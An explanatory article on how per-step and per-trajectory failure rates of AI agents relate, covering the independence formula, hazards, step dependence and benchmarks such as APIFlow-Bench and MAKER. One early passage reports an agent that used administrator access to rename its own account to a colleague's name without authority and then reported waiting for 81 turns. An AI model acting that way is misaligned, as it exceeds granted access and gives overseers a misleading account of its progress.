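# Per-step and per-trajectory failure rates in AI agents, and the dependence between steps

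## What do per-step and per-trajectory failure rates measure?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task in steps, such as running code, searching the web, filling in forms or sending messages, and chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. Two common measures of how often agents fail are the per-step failure rate, which is the share of single steps that go wrong, and the per-trajectory failure rate, which is the share of whole attempts at a task that go wrong. Steps are plentiful and easy to count, but a user mostly wants to know whether the agent will finish the task and whether it will do any damage along the way. If each step fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n steps fails is 1−(1−p)^n. Whether steps are independent has to be tested with data, and "the rate for one step" can mean several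 things.

### Steps and trajectories

The software around the model, called the harness, runs a loop. On each turn, the harness gathers the text the model will read, the model requests a tool call, and the harness executes the call and appends the result to the text. The loop repeats until the model replies without a tool call, which ends the task. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that act in the physical world, describes this loop, which coding agents also use.

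A step is one pass through this loop. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing whether agents notice risks, represents a step as a triple of thought, action and observation, and a trajectory as the ordered list of these triples. In the formal description in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), the model receives all prior messages at each step, so a wrong note from step 3 is still part of the input at step 30. That alone is a reason to be wary of treating steps as independent coin tosses.

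*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real trajectory from a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting. The trajectory ended with nothing copied and the agent's account still named "Alex Turner".

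Wang and colleagues count 98 agent actions in that trajectory, 201 events in the log, 22 minutes, and two changes to anything outside the agent (the new account name and the misdirected message). Any of these units could serve as the step. In an invented example, an agent produces 100 trajectories of exactly this size, and 20 of them fail.

| What counts as a step | Steps in 100 trajectories | Failures per step | Failures per trajectory |
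|---|---|---|---|
| Event in the log | 20,100 | 0.1% | 20% |
| Agent action | 9,800 | 0.2% | 20% |
| Minute of running time | 2,200 | 0.9% | 20% |
| Change to an outside system | 200 | 10% | 20% |

The per-step figure changes by a factor of about 100 depending on the unit, while the agent and its 20 failures stay the same. Some evaluators prefer to use the time a skilled person would need for the task, which measures how demanding the task is, not how long the agent worked on it. If a person would need an hour, the same 20 failures come to 0.3% per minute of human work. A per-step rate without its unit is therefore close to meaningless, and two published rates are comparable only if both use the same unit. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by first fixing a decomposition of the problem and then defining N as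 the number of steps in it.

When a per-step failure rate is based on the steps an agent actually took, the agent partly determines the number of steps. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. If one agent fails the task after 20 steps and another fails it after 80, counting one failure each gives per-step rates of 5% and 1.25%, so the second agent looks better only because it took longer to fail.

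### Errors and failures

An error is a step that goes wrong. A failure is the outcome that a claim is about, either that the agent does not do the task or that a forbidden event occurs. Wang and colleagues similarly define an error as a deviation in the system's state and a failure as a violation of what the service promised. Their examples are a malformed tool call, which the agent can notice and correct, and an unauthorised disclosure of information, which is a safety failure whatever the final answer is.

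The Alex Turner trajectory contains both sorts of outcome. The claim "the agent will copy the repository" remained undecided until the end, since at any of those 81 turns the agent could have searched the staff directory and written to the right person. The claim "the agent will not alter accounts without authority" became false at the rename, and changing the name back would not have made it true. The probability of at least one bad step is therefore the failure rate for a forbidden action, but it overstates the failure rate for task completion whenever the agent can repair its errors.

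### The independence formula

Let each step fail with probability p. If the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds for any other, their success probabilities multiply, so all n steps succeed with probability (1−p)^n. The probability that at least one step fails is therefore 1−(1−p)^n.

| Failure rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
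| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

The chance that a trajectory contains a failure depends almost entirely on np, the product of the per-step failure rate p and the number of steps n. While np is small, the chance is roughly np, so ten steps at 0.1% give 1%. When np reaches 1, the chance is about 63%, whether from 100 steps at 1% or 1,000 steps at 0.1%, and it quickly approaches 100% as np grows further. Wang and colleagues give the usual illustration, in which an agent with 99% reliable steps drops below a 50% chance of a failure-free trajectory at step 69. They call this only a baseline, because recovery and dependence between steps can move the true figure a long way in either direction.

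The formula is still used. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies it with a 5% error rate to model how success falls as puzzle solutions get longer, and calls independence a simplifying assumption.

### From missiles to language models

Engineers had the formula long before AI agents existed. A series system works only if every component works, and its reliability is the product of the components' reliabilities. The rule is named after Robert Lusser, a German engineer. According to Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, Lusser derived it during the Second World War as a consultant on the V-1 missile, after the first ten had all been fiascos despite high-quality parts. They add that the rule is valid "under special assumptions".

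Carhart (1952) calculated in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems* that a missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, works 60% of the time, and one with 300 such components works 5% of the time. He also calculated that, to keep the whole missile's failure rate at 5%, a designer who divides it into five parts needs a failure rate of 1% for each, and one who divides it into 50 parts needs 0.1%. An agent's per-step failure rate p depends on the choice of step in the same way.

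Carhart explained that multiplying component reliabilities suits missiles because almost any component failure makes the whole missile fail. Piloted aircraft differ, he wrote, because they carry standby components and a copilot. If two guidance systems each work 75% of the time and one takes over when the other fails, the pair works 94% of the time. An agent that can reread its output and try again seems more like the aircraft, at least for errors it can undo.

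The argument reached language models mainly through the computer scientist Yann LeCun. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) wrote that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, each conditioned on those before it. LeCun argued that if each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1−e)^n, and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The step here is a single token, so n runs into the thousands for ordinary answers. LeCun (2024) used the slide again at Harvard, and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he presented it again in September 2025.

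Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recalls that LeCun was less categorical in a 2024 interview, where he granted that independence between tokens is a strong assumption. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, also accepts the algebra, but asks whether errors in trained systems that work with a verifier are independent and unrecoverable, which only data can settle.

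### Three numbers that share a name

Even after everyone agrees on what a step is, "the per-step rate" can refer to three different quantities. An invented log shows how far apart they can lie. An agent has to check a supplier's invoice against the purchase order and pay it:

1. It searches the mailbox for the supplier's invoices. Correct.
2. It opens the latest one. Correct.
3. It notes the amount and the order number. Correct.
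4. It looks up the order but swaps two digits and gets another company's. Error.
5. It compares the invoice with that order and concludes that the supplier has overcharged. Error.
6. It drafts a complaint. Error.
7. It reopens the invoice to quote from it and notices the right order number. Correct.
8. It looks up the right order. Correct.
9. It compares the amounts, which match. Correct.
10. It deletes the draft and schedules the payment. Correct.

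The **pooled step rate** is total errors divided by total steps, here 3 out of 10, or 30%. It counts the errors at steps 5 and 6, which happened only because step 4 went wrong.

The **hazard** is the chance that the first error comes at a given step, given no earlier errors. If an agent takes three clean steps and errs on the fourth, its log has one first error in four steps at risk, or 25%, and later steps don't count. One log is far too little data for a reliable estimate. With 100 logs, a tester could compute a hazard for each step position. If 90 trajectories were still clean after step 3 and nine of those went wrong at step 4, the hazard at step 4 would be 10%.

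The **isolated step rate** comes from a different experiment, in which a tester sets up the correct state before each of the ten steps and has the agent take only that step, say 20 times. The agent now mostly gets steps 5 and 6 right, since it has the right order in front of it. If 10 of the 200 tries go wrong, the rate is 5%. Testers like this number because short tests are cheap to run and easy to grade. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long chains of calls to software services, multiplies these isolated pass rates together to predict the pass rate for the whole chain.

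With n = 10, the formula gives a 97% chance of at least one error if the per-step error rate is 30%, 94% if it is 25%, and 40% if it is 5%. The agent still paid the invoice, so the log contains three errors but no failure, and the hazard of *failure* estimated from it is zero.

The pooled step rate also depends heavily on who labels the steps. In step 5 the agent made a sound comparison, but with the wrong document. An annotator who judges each step only by the information the agent had at the time would mark only step 4 as an error, which cuts the pooled rate from 30% to 10% and leaves the hazard at 25%. The labelling matters even more in the Alex Turner trajectory. If the rename and the misdirected message count as one error each and the waiting is harmless, the pooled rate over 98 actions is 2%. If each of the 81 turns of waiting also counts as an error, the rate is 85%. *Uncertainty Quantification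 for LLM Agents* (2026) shows mathematically that multiplying step success rates can mislead, and that result also depends on how the steps are labelled.

Of these quantities, the hazard is the most directly related to the trajectory failure rate. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that an agent gets through n steps without a failure is exactly the product of its chances of surviving each step given that it survived the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues use this for their reliability bound and note that it doesn't require independence between steps. Pooled and isolated rates aren't guaranteed to give the exact probability. LeCun's e also makes most sense as a hazard, the chance that the current token takes the text out of the set of correct answers given that it has stayed inside so far. His formula then requires that chance to be the same at every token, which is a strong assumption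 for a model whose input keeps changing.

### Why a safety case needs the conversion

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its main claim usually concerns a whole deployment, while its evidence comes from steps or short tasks. Missile engineers faced the same mismatch. When the Americans fired 68 captured V-2 rockets after World War II, 36 failed, and Carhart reports that the engineers established the cause in only six cases. Tests of whole systems are expensive and engineers learn little from each one, so people test the parts and calculate the reliability of the whole.

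For agents, the calculation depends on both the number of steps in a trajectory and the number of trajectories in a deployment. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, so trajectories can be short, but deployments rarely are. Suppose customers start 100,000 trajectories of 50 steps in a year, and the developer wants to claim a chance below 10% that the agent takes even one forbidden action in that time. If steps fail independently, the failure rate per step has to stay below about one in 47 million over those five million steps. If the developer tested the agent on 2,000 tasks of ten steps each, the tests cover only 20,000 steps, and none after the tenth step of a trajectory.

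## When is the formula 1−(1−p)^n right?

The formula is right whenever the hazard, the chance of a failure at a given step if there has been none before it, has the same value p at every step. Independent steps with equal risks meet this condition, and so do some agents whose errors depend strongly on one another. In this section, a failure is any event that a claim rules out, and in most of the worked examples it is an error.

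### An identity that holds for any agent

A simple count shows why the chain rule holds. Suppose a tester starts 1,000 trajectories and follows each one up to its first failure. Ten fail at step 1, twenty at step 2 and ten at step 3. The chances of getting through each step are then 990/1,000, 970/990 and 960/970. When the tester multiplies them, everything cancels except 960/1,000, which is the share of trajectories without a failure. The same thing happens for any number of steps, so with h₁ for the hazard at step 1, h₂ for the hazard at step 2, and so on:

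chance of no failure in n steps = (1−h₁) × (1−h₂) × … × (1−hₙ)

The hazard may rise or fall as the task goes on. Wang and colleagues distinguish the hazard of a single trajectory, which depends on its history, from the average hazard over all trajectories that have survived so far. The identity uses the average, so it holds even if some surviving trajectories are far more likely to fail than others.

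The formula is right if every hazard equals p, because the probability that all n steps succeed is then (1−p)^n. For example, independent steps that each fail with probability p meet this condition. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* treats independence as a sufficient condition for multiplying ordinary step success rates, and derives the exponential decline in success with trajectory length from a constant hazard.

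For any single trajectory length n, some value of p makes the formula match the observed failure rate. If an agent fails in 20% of its 50-step trajectories, that value is 0.45%, which only restates the 20%. Using the same p for 100-step trajectories predicts that 36% of them will fail. This is correct only if 20% of the trajectories that get through the first 50 steps without failing then fail in the next 50.

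Even when steps are independent, the formula is exact only if they all carry the same risk. For example, 100 independent steps might include 98 that each go wrong 0.5% of the time and two, say a database migration and a payment, that each go wrong 25.5% of the time. The average risk is 1%, for which the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one error, but the true chance is 66%. When steps are independent, uneven risks always make the true chance higher than the formula's result, though usually not by much.

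Hazards are harder to measure than pooled rates because only trajectories that have not yet failed provide data. With a hazard of 1% per step and 1,000 trajectories at the start, about 50 are still free of failure at step 300, and the expected number of first failures at that step is about 0.5. That is too few to distinguish a hazard of 1% from one of 3%.

Some published results state the condition correctly but still face this difficulty. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) study puzzles in which a language model must apply a sequence of operations exactly, so any slip is a failure. Their bound on the probability of an error-free solution uses the error rate at each step given a correct history. The bound therefore holds however strongly errors at different steps depend on one another, and they found that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely. But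 they estimated the rates from how overall accuracy falls with puzzle length, and they acknowledge that this gives the rates the bound needs only under an error model they did not verify.

Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves a similar product bound for chains of automated decisions. The bound requires each stage's error rate among the cases that all earlier stages got right. Standard calibration methods give a weaker guarantee, on the error rate over all cases, and Li did not check the stronger one in the experiments.

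### A dependent agent for which the formula is exact

The formula can be exact even when steps are far from independent. For example, suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error after a clean step and a 50% chance after an erroneous one, perhaps because it is now working from the wrong file. Until the first error occurs, every step follows a clean one (the start counts as clean), so the hazard of the first error is exactly 1% at every step. The formula with p = 1% is therefore exact, and 63% of 100-step trajectories contain at least one error.

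A tester who doesn't know the mechanism would probably use the pooled step error rate. Errors follow 1% of clean steps and half of erroneous steps, so the long-run value r of this rate satisfies r = 0.01(1−r) + 0.5r, which gives r = 0.01/0.51, or about 1.96%. With that rate, the formula gives an 86% chance of at least one error in 100 steps, but the true chance is 63%.

The pooled rate is higher than the hazard because a streak of errors lasts two steps on average. In 1,000 trajectories of 100 steps there are about 1,940 errors, but they occur in only 634 trajectories, an average of about three each. If the same number of errors had occurred independently, about 860 trajectories would have had at least one.

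Strong dependence in the opposite direction hardly affects the formula's accuracy. Suppose an error makes the agent so careful that the next step never goes wrong, while every other step still carries a 1% risk. The pooled rate drops to 0.99%, and the formula gives 63.0%, while the true value is 63.4%.

Both versions assume that the probabilities of moving between clean and erroneous steps stay the same throughout a trajectory. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits similar models to agent logs, treats this as an assumption to test before pooling data from different points in a trajectory.

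### Limits that need no assumption

However failures cluster across steps, the probability that a trajectory has at least one failure lies between the largest single-step failure probability and the sum of all the single-step probabilities. The lower limit holds because a trajectory that fails at its riskiest step has failed. The sum is an upper limit because it equals the average number of failures per trajectory. Each trajectory with a failure counts at least once toward that average, so the share of such trajectories can't exceed it.

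If the failure probability is 0.1% per step and each trajectory has 200 steps, 1,000 trajectories should contain about 200 failures. The trajectory failure rate could be as low as 0.1%, if all 200 failures occur in a single trajectory that goes wrong at every step, or as high as 20%, if they occur in 200 different trajectories. The formula gives 18.1%, which corresponds to the 200 failures being spread over about 181 trajectories.

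| Steps at 0.1% each | Lowest possible | Formula | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 18.1% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63.2% | 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95.0% | 100% |

If the per-step rates are correct, dependence between steps can raise the risk of any failure only slightly above the formula's value when the expected number of failures per trajectory is small. It can lower the risk much more, by a factor of about 180 in the 200-step case. The formula can underestimate the risk most when the expected number of failures is one, as in the 1,000-step row, and even then by at most 37 percentage points.

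The sum is very useful for rare forbidden actions. The developer who wanted less than a 10% chance of even one such action in a year needed a rate below about one in 47 million per step, if steps fail independently. Using the sum, the developer needs a rate below one in 50 million, whether or not steps fail independently. A developer who can establish the first rate can almost certainly establish the second, so there is little reason to argue about dependence between steps for this claim. It is difficult to show that the rate is correct for the steps the agent will take in deployment.

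*Odds Law* (2026), a paper on how systems built from several model calls gain and lose reliability, proves the same two limits for a chain that is correct only if every stage is correct. It also says that such a chain loses reliability geometrically with depth. That is true if the stages are independent, but at the lower limit on failure, a chain of 200 stages is as reliable as its worst stage.

### Dependence usually lowers the chance of any failure

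A real agent's trajectory failure rate could be anywhere between these limits, but a common reason to expect it to be below the formula's value is that steps in one trajectory share conditions. If the instructions are ambiguous from the start, or a website is unreliable all afternoon, every step is more likely to fail than it would be in another trajectory.

Suppose each trajectory has its own error rate q, and its steps are independent once q is fixed. A trajectory with rate q has no errors with probability (1−q)^n, so the overall chance of a clean trajectory is the average of (1−q)^n over all trajectories. Because (1−q)^n curves upward as a function of q, Jensen's inequality implies that this average is at least (1−p)^n, where p is the average q. The independence formula uses (1−p)^n as the chance of a clean trajectory, so at a fixed average error rate, differences in q between trajectories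 can raise the true chance above that value but can't lower it.

For example, an agent might use a working website in half of its trajectories, where it makes no errors, and a flaky one in the other half, where 2% of steps go wrong. The average error rate is 1% per step. Over 100 steps, all of the trajectories on the working website and 13% of those on the flaky one have no errors, or 57% overall. With p = 1%, the formula implies that only 37% would.

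Li measured a case that seems to work this way. An automated security system first classifies network traffic and then, for a known type of attack, names the variant. Each stage outputs a set of possible labels and errs if the true label is not in the set. Across six open-weight models and two datasets, the correlation between errors at the two stages averaged 0.30, though on one dataset it was close to zero. Using a different model for the second stage made no material difference, so Li attributes the dependence to cases that are hard at both stages rather than to something inside one model. An earlier version of the experiment had produced a correlation of 0.78, but in every audited case the second label only renamed the first. A high correlation between steps is therefore weak evidence of dependence until someone has checked that the steps are separate decisions.

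Li also proves a more general result that covers dependence from causes other than shared conditions. It applies when errors are "associated", meaning that any two quantities that never decrease as more steps fail are never negatively correlated. The chance of at least one error is then at most what independence would give. The persistent agent above meets this condition, which is why its true 63% chance of at least one error is below the 86% that the formula gives for its pooled rate.

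A positive correlation between every pair of steps is not enough for this. Li constructs two ways for three steps to fail, each step failing half the time and each pair having a correlation of 0.08:

| Number of steps that fail | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 4% |
| One | 0% | 69% |
| Two | 69% | 0% |
| Three | 4% | 27% |
| At least one | 73% | 96% |

Independence gives 87.5%, which lies between the two. In the second case, all three steps fail together often enough to make every pair positively correlated, but the other failures are spread over as many trajectories as possible. I don't expect many agents to fail like this, but a tester can't rule it out from pairwise correlations alone.

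At a given error rate per step, positively correlated errors generally make a clean trajectory more likely than the formula predicts, but a plausible derivation gives the opposite result. It starts from the true premise that positive correlation makes the number of errors per trajectory vary more than it would under independence. It then wrongly concludes that the chance of a clean trajectory of T steps is at most exp(−εT − cT(T−1)/2), where ε is the error rate per step and c is the covariance between errors at two steps (the chance that both go wrong, minus what that chance would be if they were independent). This bound would mean that agents with correlated errors do worse than the formula predicts, and that the gap widens with length.

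A two-step example shows that the supposed upper bound on the chance of a clean trajectory is false. Suppose each step fails 10% of the time and the two always fail together. The covariance is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09, so the bound is exp(−0.2 − 0.09), or 0.748. The chance of a clean trajectory would be 0.81 if the steps were independent, but here it is 0.90, which is above the bound.

The mistake is to infer a higher risk of failure from a higher variance. More variation around the same average means more trajectories with many errors, but also more with none. For two steps, the exact probability of no errors is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + (0.01 + 0.09) = 0.90, where 0.09 is the covariance. The false bound subtracts the covariance instead of adding it.

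### Why people expect correlation to make things worse

Correlated failures make backups less useful, because a backup helps only if it works when the main part fails. Li illustrates this with two stages that each fail 5% of the time. If they are independent, at least one fails in 9.75% of cases and both fail in 0.25%. At the measured correlation of 0.30, at least one fails slightly less often, in 8.3% of cases, but both fail almost seven times as often, in 1.7%.

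The same problem affects agents whose work passes through several automatic checks. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models a worker that is right half the time, followed by checks that each catch 70% of errors. After five independent checks, 99.8% of the accepted answers would be right. If the checks tend to miss the same errors, with a correlation of 0.3, 95.3% would be right, and the share of wrong answers would be about 20 times as large as with independent checks.

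Suppose a wrong payment goes out only if the agent misreads the amount in one step and misses the mistake when it checks in the next. Over 100 steps, the persistent agent has a 39% chance of making two consecutive errors. If errors were independent, the chance would be about 1% at the isolated rate of 1%, and under 4% at the pooled rate of 1.96%. So at a given pooled rate, persistence lowers the chance of at least one error but greatly raises the chance of a failure that requires two in a row.

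The other source of disagreement is the choice of rate. People who say that correlation makes long tasks worse usually have in mind an agent whose errors raise the failure rate at later steps above the rate measured in isolated tests. Suppose the agent takes a forbidden action at 0.01% of steps when its earlier work is correct, and at 1% of steps when it is working from an uncorrected error. Isolated tests give the 0.01% rate, and the formula then gives a risk of 1% over 100 steps. If the agent spends a tenth of its steps working from an error, its average rate is about 0.11% and the risk over 100 steps can be as high as 11%.

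This doesn't contradict the limits above, because they apply to the rates at which steps fail in real trajectories, and 0.01% was not such a rate. Wang and colleagues write that dependence can push the chance of an error-free trajectory well below the independent baseline. This can easily happen if the baseline uses rates from isolated tests. If the baseline uses the true rates, this requires errors that tend not to occur in the same trajectory, and enough steps for the expected number of errors to come near one.

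Testing steps in isolation can also overestimate their failure rates, for example if the tester's artificial starting state lacks information that the agent would have gathered in earlier steps. In *APIFlow-Bench*, agents completed long chains at a higher rate than the product of their pass rates on isolated steps.

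## Does multiplying step success rates predict how often agents succeed?

In two large tests from 2026, agents completed long tasks far more often than their success rates on short ones would predict if failures were independent. In 2025, another team built a system whose steps are close to independent, as multiplying step success rates assumes, and it made over a million correct moves in a row.

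### Chains of 20 subtasks

The most direct test is *APIFlow-Bench*. Postman, which makes tools for working with APIs (the interfaces programs use to send each other requests), built 13 simulated software services for it, each with a sequence of up to 20 subtasks. A typical subtask starts with something broken. For example, a nightly data request fails because its access token has expired, and the agent has to get a new token, fetch the current reading and report it with its reference number.

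Postman tested each subtask in two versions. In the solo version, the agent starts from the state left by a successful attempt at the earlier subtasks and does only that subtask. In the chain version, the agent starts from the world's initial state, is given only the last subtask's goal, and has to do whatever earlier work that goal requires. Nineteen models attempted 241 solo tasks and 226 chains five times each. A subtask usually takes several steps, so a solo pass rate is like an isolated success rate for a small group of steps.

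Postman multiplied the solo pass rates separately for each model in each world, so the prediction for a chain accounts for differences in model strength and world difficulty. It then compared the average prediction with the results in nine worlds that have all 20 subtasks, excluding two more worlds in which no model ever completed the full chain.

| Subtasks in the chain | Predicted from solo pass rates | Observed |
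|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 84% | about 84% |
| 20 | 41.4% | 74.4% |

The predicted pass rate for 20 subtasks corresponds to a failure rate of about 4.3% per subtask, while the observed pass rate corresponds to about 1.5%. The agreement between the two pass rates at two subtasks is weaker evidence for independence than it looks, because the prediction was too high in some worlds and too low in others, and these errors cancelled out.

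Postman estimated how often OpenAI's gpt-5.5 would pass chains of 20 subtasks from its 94.9% pass rate on solo tasks. Raising 0.949 to the power of 20 gives about 35%. The model actually passed 72.7% of the chains, counting the two worlds where every model failed. In the other nine worlds, it passed 88.9%.

### Why the chains went better than predicted

Postman offers two explanations. One is that the grader checks only a chain's final answer, the final state of the service and the earlier results that later subtasks depend on. Successful trajectories on the 20-subtask chains used a median of only 14 tool calls, although even the expired-token subtask needs at least two, so the agents must have skipped much of the work included in the product. The product also includes 20 final answers, because each solo task requires a correct answer in the required format, whereas a chain requires only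 one.

The other explanation is that competence is correlated within a session, so a model that handles the early parts of a world tends to handle the later parts too. This is plausible, but the prediction already includes differences between models and between worlds, so the correlation would have to come from the same model having good and bad attempts at the same world. Postman doesn't measure how much attempts differ in this way. Agents may also learn during a chain. An agent that has worked out how a service handles expired tokens at subtask 2 can reuse that knowledge at subtask 12, but in the solo versions it starts from scratch each time.

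The selective grading probably accounts for much of the 33-point gap, but the data don't show how much. To measure its effect, a tester could tell the agent to complete all 20 subtasks, then grade every one, so that the chain and the product cover the same work.

### Most failures came from two worlds

The 74.4% comes from 855 trajectories, but these cover only nine worlds. The models passed 4.2% of their attempts at the full chain in one world, 17.9% in another, and about 92% across the other seven. Excluding the hardest world would raise the overall figure to 83%, while including the two worlds that Postman set aside would lower it to 60.9%. If the prediction for all eleven worlds is also near 41%, a gap of about 20 points remains. The gap is probably real, but nine or eleven worlds are too few to estimate its size precisely.

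The contrast between worlds is evidence against a constant risk per subtask, which would give roughly similar pass rates in every world. The weakest model, gpt-5.4-mini, also had its failures concentrated on particular tasks. It passed 68.5% of its attempts over all tasks. If every attempt had that chance independently, the model would pass all five attempts on 15% of tasks, but it did so on 42%.

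Most failures on the nine worlds also came at the final answer, which the success rates of earlier steps don't cover. Of the 219 failing trajectories, 169 left the service in the correct state and failed only because the agent gave a wrong value, left out a field or never formally submitted the answer. All but two of these were in the two hard worlds, so the problem may lie in the final answers those two chains require. The agents seldom noticed that anything was wrong, and asked for clarification or reported that they were stuck in only seven of the 219 failures.

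### Tasks that take people longer

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours, and collected 23,392 trajectories. In half of these, the agent had a notepad. The pass rates here come from the other half.

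They conclude that success falls "super-linearly" with length, meaning faster than the independence formula predicts. This is the opposite of Postman's finding. They also derive a bound that would explain the faster fall, but it is the false bound from the previous section.

Their own numbers mostly contradict the claim. Suppose the failure rate per minute of human work were constant, every short task took five minutes, and every longer task took the shortest time in its group. These assumptions favour the formula, since assuming more time for the longer tasks would lower its predictions further.

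| Time a person needs | Observed pass rate | Constant failure rate per minute | Khanal's assumed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 76.3% | 58.2% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 19.7% | 33.9% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% | 0.15% | not given |

If agents failed at a constant rate per minute, they would almost never complete a two-hour task, but they completed about half of such tasks. Averaging over models obscures how well some of the strongest ones do, but calculating the prediction for each model before averaging raises it only to about 9%. All ten models did better on the longest tasks than their own constant rates predict.

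Khanal and colleagues instead assumed that medium tasks (5 to 30 minutes) are twice as long as short ones, and long tasks (30 minutes to two hours) four times as long. These ratios roughly match the step counts in their software examples, where a successful agent needs 4–6 steps for a short task, 8–15 for a medium one and 15–25 for a long one. They cite two cases in which agents did worse than the formula predicted. Qwen3 30B passed 22.2% of the long tasks, against a prediction of 33.0%, and Mistral Nemo passed 12.1% of the medium ones, against 28.6%.

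The same calculation for the other models gives different results. On medium tasks, six of the ten models succeeded less often than the formula predicts, one of them by only a fraction of a point. On long tasks, eight of the ten, including Mistral Nemo, succeeded more often than it predicts, so "super-linear" describes a few cases at best. As tasks get longer, success falls steeply at first and then levels off.

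They also report that trajectories on longer tasks more often end before the agent has completed even the first part of the task. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share rises from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. They interpret this as a sign that errors are correlated, but an agent still on the first part can't have carried over an error from an earlier part. The simpler explanation is that longer tasks are also harder from the start. Unlike in Postman's chains, the long tasks in this test are different tasks from the short ones, so length and difficulty vary together. The testing software also ended any trajectory that used more than 120,000 input tokens or repeated the same call too often. Long tasks are probably more likely to reach the token limit, whether or not the agent has made a mistake.

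The kind of work mattered as much as its length. On a score that gives partial credit for completed parts of a task, the models' average fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software engineering, from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research, and only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Human time, which the research organisation METR also uses to measure task length, predicts the number of steps poorly. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only 4–8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15–25. Models also differ in which kinds of work they do well. On tasks of 30 minutes or more, Llama 3.3 70B passed 12.1% in software and 68.2% in web research, so no single failure rate per minute could describe it.

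### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system designed so that multiplying step success rates would predict how often it succeeds. MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which requires moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly.

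It made separate calls to OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-mini for each move. Every call included the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position. No call included the model's earlier reasoning, so confused reasoning at one move couldn't influence later ones.

This design makes the isolated step rate at any move equal to the hazard, two of the rates from the first section, because until MAKER makes a mistake, each call starts from the same correct position that a tester would set up to test that move alone. Meyerson and colleagues could therefore estimate the rate on a sample of moves and multiply the step success rates to plan the full attempt. They also found that the error rate stayed about the same as they added disks, so a rate measured on smaller puzzles carried over to larger ones.

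Single calls went wrong about once in 1,000 moves, which would make a million correct moves practically impossible. MAKER therefore asked the model several times for each move and accepted an answer only when it was k votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability p, the calls are independent and only one wrong answer competes, the wrong answer wins with probability (1−p)^k / (p^k + (1−p)^k). For p = 99.9%, this gives:

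| Required lead in votes | Chance of a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

MAKER used a lead of three votes. A single success can't confirm the 99.9% chance of success, because a system with a 50% chance would also succeed half the time. The voting records are better evidence because, after the first three votes, the number of undecided moves fell roughly exponentially with each further vote, as the theory predicts.

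The result doesn't transfer easily to ordinary agents. MAKER received a complete strategy, every position had one correct next move, and nothing outside the system could change. Meyerson and colleagues call this kind of work execution, as opposed to insight, and leave open which real tasks people can break down into steps this small.

### When votes share an error

Voting also needs independence between calls that answer the same question. Even if steps are independent of one another, the votes on one difficult step can all be wrong together.

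Meyerson and colleagues tested whether the model repeats errors on the same move by running it twice on 10,000 sampled moves. No move went wrong both times, but the test could have missed rare moves that always mislead the model. If one move in 10,000 did so, the test would still have had a 37% chance of finding no repeated errors. A million moves would then include about 100 of them, and MAKER would certainly fail.

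MAKER's full attempt did show some shared errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The number was much higher when the analysis included very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. MAKER discarded both kinds, since they often indicate that the model's reasoning has gone wrong, and this reduced the number of moves that both votes got wrong.

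Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. In the sample wrong answers, the model had misread a list of disks and taken the bottom disk of a peg for the top one. These answers moved the wrong disk but gave two different versions of the resulting position. MAKER counted the versions as different answers, so the wrong votes were split and the correct answer won. If more than half of the calls had given the same wrong answer, requiring a larger lead would only have made that answer more certain to win. The worst step therefore limits the reliability of a system like this, and an average error rate doesn't show how bad that step is.

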